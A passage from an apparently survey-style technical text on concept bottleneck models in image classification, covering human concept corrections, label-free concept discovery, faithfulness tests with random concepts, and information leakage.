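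On the x-rays, corrections also helped a linear predictor less than a small three-layer network, though the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of exact concept values that a linear predictor can't represent, and the encoder's errors hid this dependence before the corrections.

The results on birds are also optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the "true" values are the majority labels for the species, so each correction gives the model information about the answer. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept removed all errors on CUB but left about 29% of predictions wrong on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs. Corrections cannot supply information that the concept list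 leaves out. In the paper's simulations, hiding half the concepts needed for the label left an error of about 13% after all corrections, compared with zero when none were hidden.

### Choosing which concept to correct

A person is unlikely to check all 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order of corrections matters. Koh and colleagues corrected groups of bird concepts in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant. Shin and colleagues compared random selection with several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest rule selects the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, it halved the error after 12 corrections per photograph, compared with 43 for random selection.

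An uncertain concept may have no effect on the label, however. Another rule estimates how much the label probabilities would change with each possible answer, weighting each answer by its probability:

$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat y_{i=1}$ holds the label probabilities if concept $i$ is present, $\hat y_{i=0}$ holds them if it is absent, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. This rule did best on SkinCon, though it beat random selection by a smaller margin there. With $k$ concepts, the rule requires about $2k$ extra runs of the predictor, a small burden compared with a doctor's time.

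Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty, influence on the label and the cost $q_i$ of asking:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\,\text{uncertainty}_i + \beta\,\text{influence}_i - \gamma\,q_i$$

They tuned the three weights on validation data. For chest x-rays, they set the cost of a question at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much expertise it required. Their method, which chooses questions separately for each image, did better than asking in a fixed order on bird images, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the gain after five questions is given as 5–10% over competitive methods in the paper's abstract and 20–25% over any fixed order in its results section.

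Their measure of influence can miss a useful concept because it averages the label's probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current probability. Suppose a bird is a cardinal with probability 0.9 if its crest is red and 0.1 if it isn't, and the two answers are equally likely. The average is 0.5. If the current probability is also 0.5, the measured influence is zero, even though the answer would almost settle whether the bird is a cardinal. Shin and colleagues' formula avoids this by measuring the size of each change before averaging.

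In one photograph, the fixed order led to questions about bill shape and wing colour, which were visible. Chauhan and colleagues' method selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These choices are sensible if someone knows the answers, as the simulation assumed, but a person with only the photograph could not see these features. The method seems better suited to medicine, where a doctor can order another test.

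Shin and colleagues also found that the same number of corrections helped more when they came from different groups, since ruling out a black wing adds little once a person has confirmed that the wing is red. Dividing a fixed total of corrections so that difficult photographs received more also worked better than giving each photograph the same number. All of these experiments used recorded labels, and Knab and colleagues report that systematic tests with real users are still scarce.

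### Passing a correction on to related concepts

If a person tells a standard CBM that a bird is mainly yellow, its estimate for "yellow crown" doesn't change. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic CBM addresses this by learning which concepts tend to occur together. It gives the concepts' logits a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. When a person corrects concept $j$, moving its logit from $\mu_j$ to $\eta_j'$, the mean for every other concept $m$ becomes

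$$\mu_m' = \mu_m + \frac{\Sigma_{mj}}{\Sigma_{jj}}\,(\eta_j' - \mu_j)$$

Suppose both logits have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The logit for "mainly yellow" starts at −1 and the logit for "yellow crown" at −0.5, a probability of 38%. When a person corrects "mainly yellow" to "yes", the method raises its logit as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which here is by 2.58. The logit for "yellow crown" then rises by $0.8 \times 2.58 = 2.06$ to 1.56, a probability of 83%. The confidence region replaces the percentile trick, and the predictor receives the corrected concept as a plain "yes".

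An earlier design predicted each concept from the ones before it. A correction therefore updated only the later concepts directly, and prediction took about 15 times as long as with a standard CBM.

The stochastic CBM still has to pick a single logit to stand for "yes". Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoids this by assuming that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, such as "all-black bird", and that concepts are independent within a type. After a correction, Bayes' rule updates the weight $\pi_t$ of each type $t$:

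$$\pi_t' = \frac{\pi_t\,P(c_j \mid t)}{\sum_u \pi_u\,P(c_j \mid u)}$$

For example, suppose a photograph has a 0.3 probability of showing a yellow type of bird and a 0.7 probability of showing a brown type. "Mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have a probability of 0.9 in the yellow type and 0.1 in the brown type. At first, the probability of a yellow crown is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. If a person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, the probability of the yellow type rises to $0.27/0.34 = 0.79$, and the probability of a yellow crown rises to 0.74.

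Park compared the designs on CUB, correcting the most uncertain concept each time. The standard CBM in this comparison passes only yes-or-no values to its predictor.

| Model | Accuracy, no corrections | Accuracy, five corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic CBM | 67.7% or 69.9%, depending on the version | 87.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% |

These are large gains, but CUB is an especially favourable test because its concept labels are set by species, so one answer can rule out every species with the opposite value. On CIFAR-10, where an image-and-text model supplied the concept labels, average accuracy over the series of corrections was 84.5% for Park's model, 83.0% for the better stochastic version and 81.9% for the standard one. Real people's answers would also be less reliable than CUB's species labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that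 workers' answers matched those labels about 82% of the time. If errors were independent, all five answers would match for only 37% of photographs. Park reports that the latent class model also handles users' mistakes better.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea to variables that hold information missing from the concept list, so a correction can update them too. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts the most useful concepts first. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, correcting three of the 40 concepts brought accuracy close to perfect.

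These corrections don't fix the encoder, so a flaw that looked like a bone spur in one x-ray will probably cause the same mistake in the next. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by estimating how the model's weights would have differed if the corrected labels had been in the training data, then adjusting the weights without retraining. Knab and colleagues describe another approach, a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar images.

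### Inside the model and in the world

Correcting a concept also tests whether the predictor's output depends on it. If changing "narrow joint space" from yes to no lowers the grade from 3 to 1, the grade depended on that value. This is stronger evidence than a deletion test on a SENN gives, because a SENN computes new coefficients for each image, while a CBM's predictor is fixed. Any other x-ray with the same concept values would therefore get the same grades before and after the correction. The test doesn't show why the encoder scored the joint space as narrow.

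When a model also updates related concepts after a correction, it is harder to tell which concept changed the label. If a person marks a bird as mainly yellow, the model updates the crown as well, and the label changes to "yellow warbler", the cause could be the main colour, the crown or both. Updating related concepts improves accuracy, but someone who wants to know the effect of one concept should hold the others fixed.

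Koh and colleagues stress that they change a value "within the model, not on that concept in reality". In their hypothetical example, swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it. A CBM could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong value for swelling could make the predicted grade more accurate. But reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not cure the arthritis.

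*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes editing the image from correcting a predicted concept. If someone repaints a bird's wing red in the photograph, the encoder runs again and any of its concept values may change. Changing only the value for "red wing" doesn't involve the encoder.

Knab and colleagues note that most CBMs learn correlations and have no explicit model of cause and effect. A concept list can be enough to predict every grade correctly even if it omits common causes, such as an old injury that produced both the swelling and the arthritis. But the list would have to include those causes for the model to predict what would happen if a doctor changed something in the patient.

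## Where do the concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

Koh and colleagues could train their models because radiologists and online workers had already labelled the concepts. Few datasets come with such labels, so later researchers have taken concepts from other datasets, from language models, or from the network itself.

Knab and colleagues separate the task of deciding which concepts a model will use and what they mean from the task of connecting each concept to patterns in the images. A clearly defined concept can still have a bad detector. For example, a language model can propose "black crown" as a concept for birds, but the unit with that name might respond to dark birds in general.

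### Converting a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that somebody has already trained and leave its weights alone. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, and compute a concept activation vector $v_i$. The images can come from a different dataset. An image with activations $a$ then gets the concept score

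$$s_i = \frac{a \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

A linear classifier predicts the label from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. If this loses too much accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear classifier, the residual, which corrects the first one's mistakes using the raw activations instead of the concept scores.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
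| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (0.5 is chance) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

The paper describes the concepts-only model as comparable to the original everywhere except CIFAR-100, which is generous given the 11-point loss on CIFAR-10. The skin-lesion model does well with only eight concepts, but its task is just to tell benign from malignant, and a linear classifier needs one direction to separate two classes. Eight directions that all correlate with malignancy might be enough, whatever each of them detects.

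The method can also use CLIP instead of example images. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into vectors in the same space. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concepts for each class from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". This raised the concepts-only accuracy to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

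Deleting a weight from the final classifier changes every prediction, unlike correcting a concept in Koh and colleagues' models, which fixes only one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people could repair a model by deleting weights. In one of nine scenarios, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs had no cats. Thirty volunteers with machine-learning experience saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They took about 34 seconds per scenario, and accuracy on the class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The volunteers had little information besides the concepts' names, so they must have learned something true about the model from those names.

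### Asking a language model

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues removed the need for a concept database in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). Their pipeline has four steps:

1. They prompt GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the features that matter most for recognising each class.
2. They filter the answers. They drop near-duplicates, meaning concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one already in the set, and concepts that get no high CLIP scores on the training images. They also drop phrases longer than 30 characters, as *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) recounts.
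3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept. A new linear layer on top of the chosen network learns to reproduce each concept's pattern of scores across the images.
4. A sparse linear classifier learns to predict the label from the new layer.

The finished model no longer needs CLIP and can be built on any image network. Yang and colleagues' LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle* (2022), instead runs CLIP on every new image and uses the similarities between the image and the concept texts as concept scores. GPT-3 again writes the descriptions. According to *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), a second language model cuts them into short phrases, and any phrase containing a class name either has the name removed or is dropped. LaBo then picks concepts for each class one at a time, favouring those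 that separate the class from others and differ from those already picked.

These filters judge phrases by their wording and their CLIP scores, so odd concepts get through. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts that a language model had proposed for photographs of skin lesions. "Warm to the touch" is easy to understand, but a photograph can't show it. The model would still compute a number for it and could use that number in a diagnosis.

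### Discovering the features first

One way to avoid undetectable concepts is to look for features the network already has and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. For activations $a$, it computes a value $h_j$ for each dictionary direction $d_j$ and rebuilds the activations:

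$$h = \max(0,\, W_E^\top a), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most values at zero. In the earlier example, three features share two units, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the dictionary contains those three directions, the activations $(1, 0)$ become the values $(1, 0, 0)$, and the autoencoder rebuilds them exactly. A dictionary with directions 60 degrees to either side of $(1, 0)$ could also rebuild them, but it would need a value of 1 on both, which doubles the penalty. The penalty therefore favours directions that match features the network often uses one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise them.

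Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for a large set of web images. They named each feature after the word, out of the 20,000 most common in English, whose CLIP vector was closest to the feature's dictionary direction. The named features form the bottleneck, with a linear classifier on top, and the same features are used for every task. On ImageNet, the model reached 72.9% accuracy, close to the 73.3% of a linear classifier on CLIP's raw activations.

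The names depend on the word list. Two features were both named "bridges", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues removed that word from the list, the arch-bridge feature became "prague" and the suspension-bridge feature became "lisbon", after cities with famous bridges of those kinds, although the features still detected the same things. In a user study, people found the autoencoder's features more consistent than CLIP's own units, but they often could not make sense of the features furthest from any word.

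Rao and colleagues also tested whether editing the concepts could stop a model from relying on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, every training photograph of a landbird has a land background and every waterbird has water. The test photographs mix them. They trained a classifier that used five concepts per class, then kept or removed the concepts related to birds:

| Concepts kept | All test photographs | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
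| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 93.3% |
| Only bird concepts | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% | 91.4% |
| No bird concepts | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts helped most where the background was misleading, as expected if the names are roughly right. But accuracy on waterbirds was still 20 points lower on land than on water. Some of the features with bird names probably also respond to the scenery.

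De Santis and colleagues go further in separating a concept's meaning from its detector. Their model, M-CBM, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the image classifier's activations, so it doesn't need CLIP. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature strongly and ten that don't, and it proposes a name, which they treat as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new layer learns to predict those marks. This layer's prediction replaces the autoencoder's feature as the concept. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

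The new layer can end up representing something other than the feature it was based on. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, the layer learns what the name describes instead. An M-CBM is therefore a new model that reaches its predictions in its own way, even though its concepts come from the original network. *PCBM-ReD*, the method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), stays closer to the original. It also extracts concepts from the network's activations and names them with a multimodal language model, but it then rebuilds each image's activations from a few of the concepts and predicts the label from the rebuilt activations.

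### Do the names matter?

According to De Santis and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that a model retrained with random words in place of all its concept names could match the accuracy of one trained with real concepts.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generated the concept directions from random numbers instead of words. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions until it approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Published models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

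The reason is simple linear algebra. Put the concept directions in the rows of a matrix $P$, so that the concept scores are $s = Pa$. The original classifier computes $Wa$. If $P$ has at least as many independent rows as there are activations, its pseudoinverse $P^\dagger$ undoes the projection, and

$$Wa = (WP^\dagger)\,s$$

A linear classifier with weights $WP^\dagger$ therefore makes exactly the original predictions from the concept scores. For example, if the two activations are $a = (3, 1)$ and the class score is $2a_1 - a_2$, the class score is 5. Two arbitrary "concepts", $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, give the concept scores 5 and 2. Weighting these by $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac53$ gives $\tfrac53 + \tfrac{10}{3} = 5$, and the same weights recover the class score for every other input.

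Real networks need fewer concepts than this suggests, because their activations tend to occupy only part of the activation space. If the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with basis $U$, then $a = U(PU)^\dagger s$, and $m$ random directions are enough to recover $a$ from $s$. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy was preserved with about half as many concepts as activations.

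A classifier can undo a set of excellent concept directions as easily as random ones, so the experiments show only that we can't use accuracy to judge whether the real concepts were right or wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues got a better test by taking away the classifier's freedom to adapt. Elements, the dataset of artificial coloured and textured shapes, has a known rule for getting from the true concepts to each of 36 classes. They trained several bottlenecks, then compared the usual learned classifier with the fixed rule:

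| Where the concept labels came from | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, images of abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

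DINOv3 is another image model, and Grounding DINO is a detector that looks for whatever object a text describes. None of the failures were visible with the learned classifier, but with the fixed rule, the Grounding DINO bottleneck barely beat the 2.8% expected from guessing. Its 85% concept accuracy is misleading, because most concepts are absent from most images and a detector that rarely finds anything is usually correct. These models were trained on photographs, which look unlike plain shapes on a white background, so the failures are probably worse here than they would be on birds.

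Flipping a quarter of the labels at random did almost no harm because the mistakes cancelled out in training. Consistent mistakes don't cancel. If a labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water, the concept layer learns to detect water. For the models Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, training on the faulty labels $\tilde c$ gives the same result as training on the true labels $c$ when the errors are unrelated to the activations:

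$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a\big] = 0$$

The abstract patterns were labelled correctly, but a direction that finds stripes in wallpaper may not find them on a small square. A developer can check for this problem without concept labels from the new task by training a classifier to use activations to distinguish the original images from the new ones. The more accurately the classifier did this, the more the concepts' accuracy fell on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9.

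### Allowing only a few concepts per decision

A classifier usually has to combine a large share of the scores to undo a random projection. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models in *VLG-CBM* (2024) at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. If the NEC is five, for example, a classifier can't rebuild the activations, because it can use only five of several hundred random directions for each class. Their model, VLG-CBM, trains its concept layer on labels from Grounding DINO, and its lead over earlier models was largest when the NEC was small.

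Limiting the number of concepts per decision fails if a single concept can stand for a class. VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes, then runs the detector for each concept only on images of its assigned classes. A concept assigned only to cardinals can be positive only for cardinals, so its unit learns to detect cardinals, whatever the concept is called. De Santis and colleagues confirmed this on CUB by giving VLG-CBM random words, with which it came close to the original network's accuracy using about 1.5 concepts per decision. When they instead labelled every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially, and real concepts did slightly better than random words if the model could use only a few.

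De Santis and colleagues also changed the count. With three classes, an NEC of five leaves the whole model at most 15 concepts, although a varied class may need many concepts across its images and only a few for each one. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is measured per image. It multiplies each concept's score by its weight, ignores the sign, and counts how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total. If the products are 4, 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.2, the count is four. At an average of five, the models compared as follows:

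| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept labelled on every image | 69.1% | too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 38.2% | 46.7% |

Discover-then-Name's 72.9% on ImageNet evidently relied on many small contributions. It also has to use CLIP as its underlying network, which explains part of its gap on CUB. M-CBM was clearly more accurate than its random-word version with three to five concepts, but about equally accurate with ten or more. Even with tight limits on the number of concepts, random words did much better than chance. Such limits make it harder, but not impossible, for a classifier to work without relying on what the concepts mean.

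### How good are the labels?

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three models with existing human or built-in labels. One of the models, LLaVA, is a language model that accepts images. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

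| Labelling model | CUB, precision / recall | CelebA faces | Shapes3d (computer-generated objects) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No model was best on every dataset, and all of them did badly on Shapes3d, whose concepts include "red" and "sphere". The models' vocabularies surely include these words, but the models seem to have trouble detecting the concepts in unfamiliar images, as Grounding DINO did on Elements.

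Grounding DINO's figures on CUB seem suspiciously high. CUB's reference labels are set by species, so a pipeline that runs the detector only on species already known to have a concept would get high precision almost automatically. In De Santis and colleagues' experiments, the detector ran on all the images, and a concept layer trained on its labels scored only 62% on CUB, where chance is 50%. M-CBM's layer scored 90% on its own concepts, but this comparison somewhat favors M-CBM because its positive examples came mainly from the images that activated each feature most.

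Here again, a model predicted well despite having poor concepts. On Shapes3d, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 at recognising a red pill, nearly as high as the 0.99 of an ordinary CBM with true concept labels. Its concepts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.31, against 0.99 for the ordinary CBM. Guessing normally gets 0.5 on this measure, so either many concept scores ran in the wrong direction or the scale is not the usual one. In both cases, the label-free CBM had the worse concepts. Debole and colleagues tested fairly small models, and larger ones may label better but cost more.

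### Finding the right part of the picture

CLIP normally summarises a whole image in one vector, which suits "beach" better than "yellow throat". A bird with a yellow belly can get a high score for "yellow throat" because the image contains yellow and a throat. VLG-CBM reduces this problem by using the detector's boxes and can add cut-outs of the boxed regions to its training images. Knab and colleagues describe models from 2025 that divide the image into segments, or that compare it with typical image segments of a concept instead of with text.

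Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, let each concept learn where to look. CLIP turns the image into one vector per patch plus one for the whole image. Each concept $i$ has a learned query $q_i$, which assigns a weight to every vector, and the weighted average $e_i$ is compared with the concept's text vector $t_i$:

$$\alpha_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Kq_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad e_i = V^\top \alpha_i, \qquad s_i = \cos(e_i, t_i)$$

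The rows of $K$ and $V$ are learned transformations of CLIP's vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a query. The query for "yellow throat" can give most of its weight to patches near the throat. An earlier method, DOT-CBM, matches patches to concepts by solving an optimisation problem, which Zhong and colleagues criticise as slow and too dependent on CLIP's existing estimate of which patches matter. They also had a language model write the concepts from reference texts collected about each class, rather than from what it learned in training.

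Their model was more accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, but given the random-word experiments, this is weak evidence about the concepts. Its training also has the same weakness as VLG-CBM's labels. The loss raises the scores of all the concepts associated with an image's class and lowers the rest, whether or not the image shows them. If a bird's species has orange legs but long grass hides them, the loss still rewards a high score for "orange legs", and the query has to base that score on other parts of the image.

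## Does a concept's value carry only that concept?

A concept score can be correct and still contain information about something else. Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell northern cardinals from summer tanagers, and its only concept is "red wing". The concept is true of both species, so it can't separate them. But the encoder outputs 0.97 for cardinals and 0.91 for tanagers, and the predictor has learned to compute

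$$\text{score for cardinal} = 100\,(\hat c - 0.94)$$

The score is +3 for cardinals and −3 for tanagers, so the model labels every photograph correctly. A person who reads the explanation learns only that the bird has a red wing. If that person confirms the red wing and sets the value to 1, the score becomes +6 for both species, and the model labels every tanager a cardinal.

The extra information is an example of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides it into two types, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's value for it, and $Y$ the label. Task leakage means that the model's value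 reveals more about the label than the true value does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about another concept $j$:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

If the two species are equally common, the true value of "red wing" is always 1 and gives 0 bits about the species, while the model's value gives 1 bit. Cardinals have a crest and tanagers don't, so the model's value for "red wing" also gives 1 bit about whether the bird has a crest. Inter-concept leakage can help a model, because one concept's value can compensate for an error in another.

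Both definitions compare the model's value with a label, which is usually yes or no. A tanager's wing may be a lighter red, and 0.91 would then describe it more precisely than "yes" does, but the definitions still count the difference as leakage. This is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to consist of the named concepts, because a reader would take 0.91 for a level of confidence and couldn't tell that it stood for a shade.

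### More accurate than the true concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by jointly training models on Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays with one concept at a time. These models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, while predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The estimated concept predicted the grade better than its true value did, so the estimate must have contained other information from the x-ray.

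Joint training directly rewards the encoder for putting extra information about the grade into the concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent and sequential training largely avoid this problem because their encoders never learn from the grade. However, sequential training seems to have a milder version of the problem in their results, since the estimated value predicted the grade better than the true value did for nine of the ten concepts.

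Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how a concept's value can carry information beyond that concept. They trained an encoder to recognise two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were false for every image. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two probabilities. True concept values would give 50% accuracy, but the predictor reached 69%.

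The encoder had never trained on the odd-or-even task, but its probability for "is 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so images of different digits get different small probabilities. These probabilities had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position was enough to classify 86% of the digits as odd or even. Any graded concept score can pass on information about the input in this way.

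Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out information needed to predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent properties and a label that was positive when at least two of them held. A jointly trained model received concept labels for only two of the properties. The true values of those two allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave both labels equally likely. The model's accuracy exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing property, with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

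An unlabelled third unit, added to hold the missing property, often failed to learn it, and the two labelled units continued to leak it. Concept whitening did not stop leakage either. After it had removed the correlations between axes, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the axes reserved for other concepts, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. The later layers also receive an axis's whole feature map, whereas the usual checks reduce it to a single number.

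### Predicting the tail from the head

Leakage concerns what a concept's value reveals. A separate question is which part of the photograph the value came from. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for bird concepts and found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, while those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warn that heat maps may be a poor tool for this.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same thing by blacking out parts of the photographs. On CUB, covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. In one photograph, the model's prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same after they covered the tail. The gap was wider for photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 for the related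 part and 0.095 for an unrelated one. Patches of average colour gave similar results, which suggests that the findings weren't just due to black patches being unfamiliar inputs.

CUB's species-level labels encourage this behaviour, because they reward a model for predicting the right leg colour even when the legs aren't visible in the photograph. Raman and colleagues also proved that an encoder can predict a concept accurately from other concepts alone if enough of them are strongly correlated with it. Suppose ten other concepts are each present in 30% of birds, independently of one another, and each indicates the tail colour with 95% reliability when present. By their bound, an encoder that ignores the tail can then predict its colour with an error of at most $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$.

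A third experiment used artificial images in which the shape in one position gave no clue to the shapes in the others. Seven-layer networks recognised every shape correctly, but Raman and colleagues could still change a concept's prediction from one extreme to the other by altering only pixels outside its shape. They placed no limit on the size of these changes, which makes the result less worrying. When they covered shapes instead, covering the concept's own shape affected its prediction about ten times as much as covering another shape.

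Raman and colleagues treat this problem as separate from leakage. An encoder that predicts the tail colour from the head and outputs a plain "yes" or "no" may leak nothing, but an explanation that mentions the tail would still mislead the reader about which part of the input the model used.

### Wrong concepts, right labels

A model can also predict every label correctly while getting every concept wrong. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two lamps is on, and a model with this rule built in learns from the labels alone. It may learn to report each lamp's state in reverse. If only the first lamp is on, the model reports that only the second is on, and the rule still gives the correct label. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed such cases in 2023.

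The definitions of leakage don't capture this failure, because swapping "on" and "off" doesn't change the mutual information. Correcting the concepts one at a time does expose it. If a person corrects the first lamp, the model then has both lamps marked as on and predicts the wrong label. Correcting the second lamp as well makes the label right again. A few labelled examples of either lamp would rule out the swap, so the risk is greatest for models that learn their concepts with few or no concept labels.

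### Rounding the values

The simplest remedy for leakage is to use "hard" concepts, rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. In the opening example, 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, so the predictor can no longer separate the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. A model with graded values still classified the data accurately, but rounding reduced its accuracy to nearly 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

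Rounding a concept's value to 0 or 1 removes any information in the decimals, but the value can still leak information through its errors. If the encoder recognises the red wing on every cardinal and misses it on every tanager, the value is 1 for cardinals and 0 for tanagers, which reveals the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that hard models cannot leak "by definition", but this is true only of leakage through the decimals. Mahinpei and colleagues raise a different concern about hard concepts. They found that 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts were enough to classify 78% of digits correctly as odd or even. Under the mutual-information definitions this isn't leakage, because the true values of those concepts contain the information too. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same problem with random concept directions.

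### Routes around the concepts

Rounding leaves a model with only its concepts, so accuracy falls if the list is incomplete. A side channel gives the predictor a second input that isn't tied to any concept. Havasi and colleagues proposed one in 2022 so that training would no longer push extra information into the concept values. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' residual classifier serves a similar purpose, and a hybrid model adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck. These designs make the extra information easier to locate, but they don't explain it. The predictor may also rely on the side channel and make little use of the concepts.

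A concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each concept's single number with a vector. For every image, the network computes one vector $c_i^+$ for the concept being present and another, $c_i^-$, for its being absent, then mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, c_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\, c_i^{-}$$

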